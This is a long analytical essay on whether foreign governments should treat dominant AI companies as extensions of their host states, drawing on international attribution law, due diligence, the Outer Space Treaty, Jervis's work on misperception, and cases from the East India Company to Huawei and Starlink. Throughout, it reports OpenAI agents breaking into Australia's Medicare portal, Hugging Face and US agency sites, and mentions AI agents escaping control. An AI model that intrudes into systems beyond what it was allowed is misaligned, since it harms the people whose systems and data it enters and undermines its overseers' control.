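Thirteen years later, in 1999, a different court set a lower standard. The appeal judges of the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army had been acting for the government in Belgrade when Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, took part in abuses against civilians. They held that *overall control* was enough for an organised group with a chain of command. The state must finance or equip the group and also help plan its general activity, but it need not order any particular act. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions from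 the state. They worried that states would otherwise escape responsibility by working through private forces.

In 2007, the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The Court said overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but using it to decide state responsibility stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility almost to breaking point. It applied the effective control test instead and found that Serbia had not itself committed the genocide.

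Neither test makes the Medicare breach an act of the United States. The looser test could apply to OpenAI because a company has a chain of command, but it would require the US government to have helped plan the company's general activity. A Pentagon award and a say in who received one new model fall well short of that.

The two tests would produce different results if the firm and its host state partly merged, as players in the AI war games tended to arrange late in a race. For example, the state might pay for a dominant firm's data centres, place officers on its staff and agree its yearly programme, while the firm's managers decide on each operation. If the firm then wrecked a training run in another country, this would be an act of the host state under the overall control test. Under the effective control test, it would be one only if the victim could prove that officials directed that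 particular attack.

The ICJ's test is the safer one to plan around, since the court decides disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. But the test is weak here because it favours a host that funds a firm generously and deliberately avoids learning the details, and because it requires proof that the victim can rarely get.

Under both tests, the power to stop a company's activities also does not count as control. For a company's act to be attributed to a state, the state must have had the power to direct the company and used it. On the day of the breach, the Commerce Department's June directive was still keeping Anthropic's newest models offline, but shutting down a lab's products is not control over what the lab does. If it were, every government would be responsible for every business it could close.

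### Answering for harm that the state did not cause

A state's power to stop a company's harmful act matters under a different rule, known as due diligence. A state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. If it doesn't, it is responsible for that failure, but the harmful act is still attributed to whoever committed it.

The leading case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible. The Court reasoned that Albania had watched the channel so closely that nobody could have mined it without the authorities knowing, and that they had not warned the approaching ships. It said every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other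 states' rights, and it ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000.

Arbitrators had already applied a similar idea to a private company. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from the company's smelter in British Columbia damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The tribunal's final award, in 1941, made Canada responsible for ensuring that the smelter stopped causing damage.

Serbia's case shows that a state can still break international law when a group's acts are not attributed to it. The International Court of Justice cleared Serbia of committing genocide but found that it had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because it had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew of the danger and did nothing. The Court ordered no compensation, since Bosnia could not show that Serbian pressure would have stopped the killing.

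The main obstacle in the Medicare case is showing that the United States knew of the breach. OpenAI didn't find it until August, and nothing suggests that American officials knew before then. A state can also be at fault for ignoring a risk it should have seen, but that argument was weaker in June than it is now. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. If another agent broke into a foreign ministry now, Washington could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseen. It would have to show what it had done to prevent such a breach, and a tribunal might not consider a voluntary accord with the companies sufficient.

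Australia would also face disagreement among governments about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace at all. A UN group of government experts listed it in 2015 only as a voluntary norm. Governments also disagree about whether entering another state's computers without causing damage breaks international law. France has said that penetrating its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. And because a state usually owes the duty for activity on its own territory, if OpenAI had run the agent in a data centre outside the United States, the state hosting the centre might owe a duty too.

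The duty of due diligence depends on what the host state is able to do. A host that could have stopped a dominant firm and chose not to is in breach, but one that has lost the power to stop it may have a defence if it tried everything in time. A foreign government's legal claim against the host would therefore be weakest in the most dangerous situation, when the host can no longer control the firm.

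### The rule for space

States agreed on a different rule for space. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. It must also give private operators "authorization and continuing supervision". A victim doesn't need to prove the state's instructions, control or knowledge. The United States has therefore been responsible for Starlink satellites since the first launch, although SpaceX, a private company, owns them.

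The rule was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in. They agreed to admit companies and hold their states responsible for them. Lawyers still disagree about how much the rule covers. The treaty does not define "national activities", and some read Article VI as requiring states to make companies comply with the treaty, rather than as making everything a company does in space an act of its state.

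Under a similar treaty for AI, Australia could have raised the Medicare breach directly with the US government, though it would still have needed a rule that the intrusion broke. The White House would also have had a strong reason to know what OpenAI's training runs were doing.

Such a treaty would be much harder to get today. When states agreed to Article VI, companies had hardly begun to operate in space, so accepting responsibility for them was a small commitment. In AI, companies are already dominant. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law, that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by a Stanford University index. He thinks Verity Harding, one of the writers he reviews, exaggerates when she calls AI a blank sheet for global norms, like space in the mid-twentieth century.

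Under the treaty, a host would have to authorise and supervise everything its firm does, so it would have inspectors inside the firm and a legal stake in its conduct. Other states could then hold the host responsible, but they would also have a better argument for treating the firm's power as the host's.

### Whom Canberra held responsible

Australian ministers directed their public complaints at the company. Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" by phone, and Marles said the government had made clear to OpenAI that the access was unacceptable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Asked about the wider series of breaches, Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain them.

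On 6 October a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

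The government's next steps also focused on companies. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. They lead towards mandatory reporting of AI incidents, a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and possibly a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Marles had called the break-in unintended, which makes prosecution harder where criminal law requires a guilty mind. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty.

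Australia's approach to other governments was more general. On 21 September, three days before Albanese made the breach public, it joined more than 20 countries in a call, started by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control of the most advanced models. After disclosing the breach, Albanese used it to support the call (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026). President Trump attacked calls to slow AI down in his speech at the United Nations. It is unclear whether Australian officials also raised the breach privately with Washington.

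Australia appears to have treated OpenAI as an actor separate from the United States. It asked OpenAI to report faster and let others test its models, as it would ask a company that makes its own decisions. Americans were victims too, since AI agents had also got into the websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

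But the Australian government had other reasons to leave Washington out of it. Australia is an American ally, the damage was minor, and the government wants AI companies to invest in the country. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that it was already in a dispute with Washington over its rules for technology companies, including its ban on social media for children under 16. A government in that position might well go to the company even if it privately thought Washington should be doing more.

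Going directly to the company also had some effect. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that it had warned the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of improper access. OpenAI cares about its reputation and its Australian customers, but a dominant firm might not need either.

### What a victim may lawfully do

Attribution matters most when a government wants to retaliate. The Articles allow a wronged state to take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally break its own obligations, such as suspending part of a trade treaty. Countermeasures may target only the state responsible for the wrong, must be proportionate and not involve force, and must end when that state puts things right. Without proof that the United States had broken an obligation, Australia had no right to suspend a treaty over the Medicare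 breach. It could still ban OpenAI's products or fine the company under Australian law. It could also cancel a summit with the president, since an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation needs no legal justification.

The law on the use of force is much less settled. A state may defend itself against an armed attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it may do so on the territory of a state that did not commit the attack. The United States has argued that a state may do so if the other state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat, and used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. Many other governments have never accepted the argument.

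If a dominant firm launched an armed attack and Washington had lost the power to stop it, a foreign government could use America's own argument to justify bombing the firm's data centres in America. So even a government that sincerely regarded the firm as separate from the state might claim a right to strike the host's territory. The *Corfu Channel* judgment points the other way, at least for milder forms of self-help. The Court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the mines from Albanian waters without permission after the explosions.

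Suppose that OpenAI's agent had opened the same files at a ministry in Beijing. As in the Australian case, the act would legally be the company's unless someone could show that American officials had directed it or claimed it afterwards. Chinese officials would have no way to check that quickly. International courts take years to decide such questions, and a government that believes it is under attack may have only hours to respond. Its lawyers can advise it on whom it may lawfully hold responsible, but its generals will plan around whoever they fear, probably starting from what they already believe about how Washington and American companies work together.

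## Why governments tend to see a rival as more unified than it is

Officials who have to name an attacker within hours will rely on beliefs they already hold. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) proposed that such beliefs are predictably biased, with governments seeing the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". If he was right, foreign governments will treat a firm's power as an extension of its state's power more often than the real ties between them justify.

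### What officials see from outside

Jervis attributes this tendency mainly to ignorance. An official knows from daily experience that his own government reaches decisions through departments that bargain, misunderstand one another and ignore instructions. He sees almost none of this in a foreign government, only the finished policy. The simplest explanation is that somebody planned it, even though he knows that no plan would explain what his own government does. Once he has a pattern in mind, he fits stray events into it.

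Jervis gives the example of a dispute over Samoa that Washington and Berlin were trying to settle in the late 1880s. Their representatives on the islands kept provoking each other. Each capital tended to assume that its own representatives were obeying instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy, so each saw hostility in a government that was trying to be friendly. Unlike those representatives, who answered to their capitals, a dominant AI firm might take no instructions from its host government, so a foreign government that treated the firm's actions as official policy could be even more mistaken. Jervis adds that a government harmed by another's action is apt to believe the harm was intended, so an AI agent's accidental break-in could easily look as if Washington had ordered it.

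This tendency seems to extend beyond states. Jervis cites research on labour disputes, in which managers and unions may each wrongly believe that a distant head office controls the other side. He also cites a study of the US House of Representatives, where members of both parties tended to see the other party as more disciplined than their own.

More contact does not always help, because its effect depends on whom the diplomats meet. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly thought that Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to Japan's foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority that favoured doing so. An embassy in Washington that hears about AI companies mainly from the Pentagon could make the same mistake about them.

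Jervis devoted a chapter of his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, to the claim that governments see rivals as more unified than they are. His 1968 article, "Hypotheses on Misperception," presents this as a hypothesis supported by historical cases and psychological experiments, but doesn't measure how often governments make the mistake. Historians are also more likely to notice misreadings that led to trouble than correct readings after which nothing happened. One could test whether ignorance is the cause by comparing officials who have spent years in the rival's capital with colleagues who haven't. If Jervis is right, the officials who lived there should see less unity between the same firm and its state.

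### Projection, worst-case planning and budgets

Ignorance alone would make a government overrate the unity of any foreign country. Other mechanisms apply more directly to companies.

*Projection* means assuming that a rival's system works like one's own. Through its military-civil fusion policy, Beijing encourages its armed forces and state-owned defence conglomerates to work more closely with the civilian sector, as McFaul, Bresnick and Chou describe in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. A Chinese officer who has spent his career under that policy may see the Pentagon's awards to four AI labs as an American version of it.

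Projection can work in either direction. If the same officer projected the quarrels of his own ministries onto Washington, he would see less unity there, and Jervis's complaint is that officials fail to do this. For projection to make Washington look more unified, the officer would have to project his country's relation between state and firm while forgetting its bureaucratic disorder. That is plausible, since the disorder is embarrassing and the policy is in every official document, but it needs evidence. The best evidence would compare how different governments see the same American firm. If projection is at work, governments that command their own companies should see the firm as an extension of the American state more often than those that don't, even when they are equally hostile to the United States.

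A government can also believe that a firm is probably independent and still plan as if it weren't. Jervis mentions officials who feel that they are "playing it safe" when they treat a doubtful state as hostile, and he points out that they may be serving their own values by doing so. The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the host state can use the firm's power. If a foreign government prepares against the host and the host cannot use that power, it loses *W* to an unnecessary race. If it doesn't prepare and the host can, it loses *S* by being caught unprepared. Preparing is better whenever *pS* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W*/(*W* + *S*). If being caught unprepared is nine times as bad as an unnecessary race, the threshold is 10%, so a government that is 85% sure of the firm's independence should still prepare.

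That calculation leaves out the risk that arming against the host will discourage it from restraining a firm that is independent. Adding that risk to *W* raises the threshold, which reaches 50% when the two errors are equally harmful. Military planners usually think about states, so they may never consider an uncontrolled firm as a worst case.

A government that plans for the worst case would have distinctive records, in which analysts judge a firm to be independent but planners still count its systems among the host's weapons. These planners would care little about the company's declared principles, but they might worry less if its most dangerous systems moved to a country where the host could not seize them.

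The remaining mechanism is money, since an agency that wants a bigger AI programme gains from describing the rival's companies and armed forces as a single unit. Jervis notes that some parts of a bureaucracy feel it is their duty to be suspicious of every other state, and suspicion is easier to maintain when it also brings in funding. Evidence for this mechanism would include agencies drawing different conclusions from the same intelligence depending on who would receive the funds, or alarming descriptions becoming more frequent before budget decisions.

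### How Chinese military researchers read AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at a summit in Wuzhen, China. Kania (2017) writes in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), responded to the first victory with high-level seminars and symposiums. She adds that the PLA, which had usually learned from other countries' wars, was now learning from a game.

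Jenny Wenquan Xiao's 2025 Columbia University dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, uses a dataset of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to measure how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) reacted to the release of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which compares the real series with a weighted combination of series that the event should not have affected, chosen to match the real one before the event. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. She found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in the PLA's publications on military AI. After reading the texts, she also concluded that the Chinese military had used DeepMind's capabilities as a signal of American AI power.

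This is the closest thing to a direct test of the extension reading for an AI firm, and the firm did its work in Britain. But a count of publications only measures attention, and attention to AI could have risen that year for other reasons. The White House published two reports on AI in 2016, and the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, a plan to keep its technological lead, had interested Chinese strategists since late 2014. The synthetic control method can't by itself separate the effect of AlphaGo from that of another AI-related event in the same period.

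Foreign observers can also use a company to gauge a country's technology without believing that the state controls the company. A PLA officer who saw AlphaGo win might have concluded that the American government could order DeepMind to help it, or that if a company could do this, the Pentagon soon could too. Or he might have ignored the United States and concluded only that machines would one day help commanders make decisions, in which case a French or Japanese program would have impressed him as much. Kania's account supports this last possibility, since the strategists she describes were most interested in what AI could do for command.

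*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, most of them by people at Chinese military institutes, universities and companies. Ninety mention the United States, and the word for it appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. The most cited and most downloaded article is about AlphaGo's technical principles and their military uses. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned elsewhere that a country that falls behind in AI may never recover, because "war may not give you time to catch up".

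In one sentence of that second article, Hu names as sources of inspiration both AlphaGo, a company's game program, and Deep Green, a Pentagon research project to help commanders plan. Hu does not distinguish between their origins, but who paid for either hardly matters to an engineer interested in technique.

The sample probably exaggerates the alarm, because people who put "military" and "intelligent" in a title tend to be enthusiasts. Only a few urge caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warn that hasty adoption could bring confusion and disorder. The articles are all public and do not state the PLA's official position. Some authors also had an interest in the outcome. Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned defence electronics company, wrote in 2017 that military powers led by the United States were trying to widen the gap and that China urgently needed to catch up. His employer stood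 to gain from that advice, though it may still be right.

Other studies show that the PLA steadily measures itself against the American military, though they disagree about its ambition. In the 140 articles, the aim is mostly to narrow the gap, while Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, finds that the PLA wants to overtake the US military as well as equal it. RAND (2026) describes the goal as matching or surpassing American forces by the middle of the century. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to show what Chinese defence experts see as obstacles in their own country. Jervis would expect them to see such problems at home.

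Chinese writers also often describe Washington as if it had one mind. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, writes that the "US strategic community" had already formed a consensus by 2015. But people everywhere use "Washington thinks" as shorthand, so such phrases are weak evidence of what an author believes about any particular company. Based on the evidence so far, Chinese military writers clearly count American companies' achievements as part of American strength, but it is much less clear whether they think the US government can direct those companies.

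### Governments that tell firms and factions apart

While the PLA studied AlphaGo, Chinese censors forbade websites to stream the Wuzhen match live. Kania suggests that the reason may have been Google itself, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and cyber espionage and was still blocked there. Observers saw the Wuzhen summit as a charm offensive by a company that hoped to return. The officials who decided on market access saw Google as a firm with its own aims and a record of defying Beijing. Different offices of one government can therefore see the same company as part of its host nation's power and as an independent actor.

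For decades, the United States distinguished between Chinese firms and the Chinese military. From the 1990s, it approved exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, if the buyer's purpose was civilian, and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the military. Kot's *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025) traces how this policy gave way to restrictions on the whole country, such as the October 2022 controls on advanced chips. Kot argues that foreigners struggle to tell peaceful from military uses when private firms are subordinate to the state and civilian and military industries are closely intertwined. As Xi Jinping's policies strengthened both conditions, American officials found it harder to defend a system that depended on telling buyers apart.

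Kot's account counts against the view that governments see unity everywhere. American officials at first distinguished between Chinese buyers and stopped doing so as ties between China's firms and its army tightened, so their view followed the facts at least in part. But Kot acknowledges that he relies on a single case, and growing American fear of China could have produced both the stricter controls and the belief that its firms are indistinguishable from its army. American analysts have also overstated China's unity. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* criticises American accounts that reduce China's AI strategy to a master plan imposed from the top. Projection can't explain that error, because the American government does not run its own economy that way. Jervis's simpler explanation, ignorance of how the other side works, fits better.

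Outsiders can detect divisions even in a secretive state. Mattis, Wang and Yu (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, describe China's military and security apparatus as "visibly fractured and contested" after purges that halved the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. They still find no visible sign that Xi's own authority has weakened. But they are specialists, and unlike governments, they don't have to defend anyone against a surprise attack. Among governments, Australia's handling of OpenAI after the Medicare breach is probably the clearest recent case of treating a firm as separate from its state, but Australia is a US ally that knows Washington unusually well.

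### Whether an open quarrel should change the reading

Jervis held that people tend to fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident. A public fight between a state and a firm should therefore weaken this effect, because it is much less ambiguous than a classified contract. His explanation also centres on observers' ignorance of a rival's internal workings. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 and the lawsuits that followed reduced that ignorance by putting on record deadlines, threats and internal memoranda that foreign officials normally never see.

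Even clear evidence can take time to register. In an experiment that Jervis cites, psychologists showed people playing cards with the colours of the suits reversed. People took longer to recognise these than ordinary cards, and sometimes mistook them for ordinary cards at first. A company that defies its own government in wartime may be just as unexpected to an official from a country where companies don't do that. He could interpret the episode as something familiar, like the humbling of Jack Ma after he criticised Chinese regulators. But an American court ruled for the company, which doesn't fit that comparison, and an official who notices this will find it harder to keep assuming that the US works like his own country.

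The quarrel should have much less effect on planners who prepare for the worst. It might lower their estimate of *p* from 50% to 20%, but they will keep preparing if their threshold is 10%. It also shouldn't trouble an agency that wants a bigger budget, because the agency can point out that Anthropic switched off its newest models within hours of a government order.

Foreign reactions to that order suggest that people readily see in an event what already worried them. An analysis from Stanford finds that the main international response was concern that the United States could use a "kill switch" on AI models. Many middle powers and emerging economies were already debating their dependence on foreign technology, and the shutdown strengthened the case for national AI systems. The danger of AI agents escaping control had not been central to that debate. These governments did not misread the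 shutdown, and they would be making Jervis's mistake only if they assumed that Washington's power to stop the firm was also a power to direct it.

When a dominant AI firm and the US government disagree openly, diplomats and specialists who follow American politics closely probably become less inclined to see the firm as an extension of the state. Military planners' views should change much less, and the planners may have more influence on a decision to race or strike. A government that interprets the dispute correctly may be no more open-minded than one that misreads it. Jervis observed that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi move into his existing view just as Neville Chamberlain did, although Churchill turned out to be right.

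In the 1976 book, Jervis recommended that people arguing about an adversary ask what it could do that they "would take as evidence against the interpretation that they hold", as quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a collection of study notes. If an official regards Anthropic's refusal in February as staged and its obedience in June as proof of state control, nothing the company does can change his mind. Another official might say in advance that he would reconsider if a firm withheld from its own country's armed forces, during a war, a system they could not get elsewhere. The Pentagon had other suppliers in 2026, so Anthropic's refusal did not meet that condition, and this official could fairly say that he was still waiting for a case that did.

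## What earlier cases show

No past company had the power of a dominant AI firm, but governments have often had to decide whether to treat a foreign company's power as its host state's. Five cases can be compared on four questions: how much the host state actually controlled the firm, how the foreign government interpreted the tie between them, whether it acted against the firm or the host, and whether its action restrained the firm or set one state against another. Governments rarely publish what they believe about a company, so the answer to the second question comes mostly from what officials demanded and whom they punished.

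### The Mughal empire and the East India Company

In September 1695 an English pirate, Henry Every, captured the *Ganj-i-Sawai* as it carried pilgrims home from Mecca to the Indian port of Surat. The ship belonged to the Mughal emperor, Aurangzeb, who ruled most of India. Every's crew tortured passengers to find hidden money and raped women on board. Every had led a mutiny on an English ship the year before and took orders from nobody. Aurangzeb could not catch him, but he had power over the English merchants living in his ports.

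Those merchants worked for the East India Company, a London company with a royal charter for trade with Asia. The Company had nothing to do with the raid, but Mughal officials had some reason to suspect it. It kept troops and coined money, and it had fought a war against Aurangzeb that ended only in 1690, when it paid him a fine and asked his pardon. The Mughal historian Khafi Khan, who visited Bombay, claimed that the English there covered part of their costs by robbing pilgrim ships. After the raid, the governor of Surat put the Company's local staff in irons, partly to protect them from an angry crowd. Aurangzeb closed several of the Company's trading posts and came close to ordering an attack on Bombay.

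The Crown could threaten the Company's charter, but a letter from London took six months or more to reach Surat, so the Crown had little say in what the Company's men did from day to day. Neither the Crown nor the Company had any control over Every. The Mughal authorities went beyond the extension reading by holding the Company responsible for the crime of a man whose only link to it was that he was English. Jervis would have expected this of officials who knew so little about how England worked.

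Their pressure still had an effect. The Company promised compensation and provided armed escorts for pilgrim ships. It also lobbied its own government, which offered £500 for Every's capture in 1696. The Company doubled the reward. A London jury acquitted some of his crew of piracy, so prosecutors tried them again for stealing their ship, and the Crown hanged five men. Every was never caught, and nobody knows what became of him.

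Aurangzeb's mistake did him little harm because the Company and the Crown both wanted the pirates caught, and because the Company needed his permission to trade in India and had staff and warehouses within his reach. A government that punishes the wrong party can still get results if that party has a motive to go after the culprits.

### Iran, Britain and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company

On 15 March 1951 Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the oil industry, which the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the ancestor of BP, had run for decades. The British government had bought 51% of the company in 1914 to secure fuel for the navy. It appointed two directors with a veto, but it had promised to leave ordinary business decisions to the management, which it found hard to influence. In December 1950 American oil companies had agreed to split profits equally with Saudi Arabia. British officials wanted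 Anglo-Iranian to be more generous as well, but its chairman, Sir William Fraser, made concessions so slowly that he was ready to discuss similar terms only when the Iranian parliament was about to vote on nationalisation.

Mohammad Mosaddegh, who led the campaign to nationalise the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company and became Iran's prime minister in spring 1951, treated the company and Britain as one opponent. His government took over the company's property and, in October 1951, expelled its remaining British staff. It closed Britain's consulates in January 1952 and broke off diplomatic relations that October.

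Britain took the company's side, as Mosaddegh expected. It sent warships, organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and considered seizing the refinery at Abadan by force, a step the United States opposed. It also sued Iran at the International Court of Justice, where each government had to argue the opposite of its political position.

Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties it had accepted after a certain date. The only recent document Britain could build a case on was the 1933 concession that gave the company its oil rights. Iran and the company had signed it, but the British government had not. Britain therefore argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments. On 22 July 1952 the Court rejected this argument by nine votes to five and found that it had no jurisdiction. The British judge, Arnold McNair,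 voted with the majority.

Britain argued in court that its company's agreement with Iran was also a treaty between the two states. Iran blamed Britain for everything the company did, yet won by arguing that the agreement was only a contract with a company. Each government took the position that suited its case, so a government's legal pleadings about a firm are weak evidence of what it believes. The Court had to decide only what kind of document the concession was, and its ruling does not settle whether the company's conduct counted as Britain's.

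In August 1953 American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow Mosaddegh. The next year a consortium took over the running of Iran's oil industry. The old company held 40% of the consortium and American companies held another 40%. Iran had ended the company's monopoly, but its dispute with the company had become a dispute between states.

Mosaddegh probably overrated how far London could direct Fraser, but he was right that London would defend the company's property. A host state may defend a firm that it can't direct, especially when the state owns half the firm and collects taxes from it. American officials saw more clearly than Mosaddegh did that Fraser was a problem for British ministers too, and they urged London to make the company compromise. They still helped remove Mosaddegh, largely because they feared a communist takeover.

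### The United States and Huawei

The US government's case against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, was based on what China might make the company do. In October 2012 the House of Representatives' intelligence committee concluded that Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE could not be trusted to be free of foreign state influence. It recommended keeping their equipment out of government systems and blocking their purchases of American companies.

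ZTE replied that this finding "would apply to any company operating in China", according to The Fonecast, a mobile-industry news site. ZTE also complained that the committee had left out Western vendors and their Chinese partners, although virtually all the telecoms equipment sold in the United States was made in China. Huawei said the committee had not produced clear evidence. ZTE had a point, since a test that every Chinese company fails can't show whether a particular company is closer to the state than the others. The committee could have answered that if Beijing can pressure any company, an American telephone network should not depend on a Chinese one, however honest its managers are.

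Huawei's ties to the Chinese state remain unclear. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, is a former army engineer. The company says that its employees own it through a trade union committee, but outsiders dispute what such ownership means in China. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei says that it has never received a request to spy on customers and would refuse one. American officials often cited the law after it passed, and it strengthened their case, but many of them already distrusted Huawei. The House Intelligence Committee had reached its conclusion about the company five years earlier.

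For several years Britain read the same public facts differently. A centre near Oxford, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence officials oversaw, took the company's products apart. It found serious engineering faults, which the officials did not believe were the result of interference by the Chinese state. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its new mobile network. It reversed the decision in July, though it had not discovered any new tie between the company and Beijing. American restrictions on Huawei's chip supply had left British officials unable to vouch for its future equipment, and Britain was under heavy American pressure to drop the company.

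On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and the daughter of its founder, Ren Zhengfei, at Vancouver airport. The United States wanted her on fraud charges connected with sales to Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Beijing denied any connection, but both men flew home in September 2021, within hours of Meng's release under a deal with American prosecutors. While her case was pending, President Trump said he might intervene if it would help a trade agreement with China. Both governments were plainly treating a company executive's case as something for states to bargain over.

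China's detention of two Canadians after Canada arrested a Huawei executive made the company look like an arm of China, but it is poor evidence that Beijing could direct Huawei. Britain had also gone to great lengths for the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, whose chairman it could not control. The detentions do show that a state acting against a firm can face retaliation when the firm's host is willing to defend it, as Canada did even though the charges were American.

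American pressure did restrain Huawei. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019 and cut off its supply of the most advanced chips in 2020. Its revenue fell by nearly 30% in 2021. Huawei then turned to Chinese suppliers, and in 2023 it sold a phone with an advanced chip made in China. It had once bought its best parts from American firms, but it became central to Beijing's plan to do without them. Whether or not Huawei was an extension of the Chinese state in 2012, that description fits it better now, partly because of American policy.

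### Russia, China and Iran against Starlink

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, differs from the other cases because the Outer Space Treaty already makes the United States responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies. A foreign government that complains to Washington about Starlink may simply be following the treaty. In December 2021, for example, China told the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites that year, and it reminded states that they are responsible for what their companies do in space.

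SpaceX made major decisions about the war in Ukraine without instructions from Washington. It began sending Starlink terminals within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon relied on them. That September, Ukraine asked the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, to extend coverage to Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet there, and he refused. (His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this.) In February 2023 the company said it had also taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, though the United States had been arming Ukraine throughout. The Pentagon gained more influence over the service when it signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, but for the first year SpaceX had decided where Ukrainian forces could use it.

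Russia dealt with SpaceX both as an independent power and as an extension of American power. According to Musk's account to Isaacson, the Russian ambassador in Washington told him directly that an attack on Crimea could lead to a nuclear response. In October 2022, a Russian diplomat warned at the United Nations that commercial satellites the United States and its allies used in the conflict could become legitimate targets. Russia could address both the man who controlled Starlink and the government that benefited from it without deciding whose power it was. Chinese military researchers published a paper in 2022 that called for ways to disable or destroy Starlink if it threatened China's security.

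The best-documented case is Iran's complaint about Starlink to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellites. Under ITU rules, a ground terminal may transmit only with the permission of the country it is in, and Iran had never licensed Starlink. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* collects the decisions that its Radio Regulations Board made on the complaint at ten consecutive meetings between March 2023 and March 2026. SpaceX had registered the relevant satellites through Norway, with the United States as an associated government, so the Board, which had no procedure for sending requests to the company, sent them to those two countries.

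Iran first had to prove that the terminals worked, so it set one up on its own territory and connected to an internet exchange abroad. The Board accepted this and asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled. According to de Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*, the two governments replied that SpaceX had not authorised the use and that the users might be the Iranian government itself. American regulators also told the ITU that satellite operators can't switch off service to one country. An article republished by Kratos, a satellite technology company, pointed out that this contradicts what operators have done elsewhere.

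The Board did not believe it either, because users in Iran were seeing a warning in English and Persian, so the network could evidently locate them. SpaceX had disabled every terminal that Iran identified, but Iran could not find most of the terminals in the country, which is large and mountainous, because they are small and smugglers had spread them widely. The Board later noted that Starlink had located and shut down more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area. Iran also fell short, since it never explained in detail what it had done to find the terminals.

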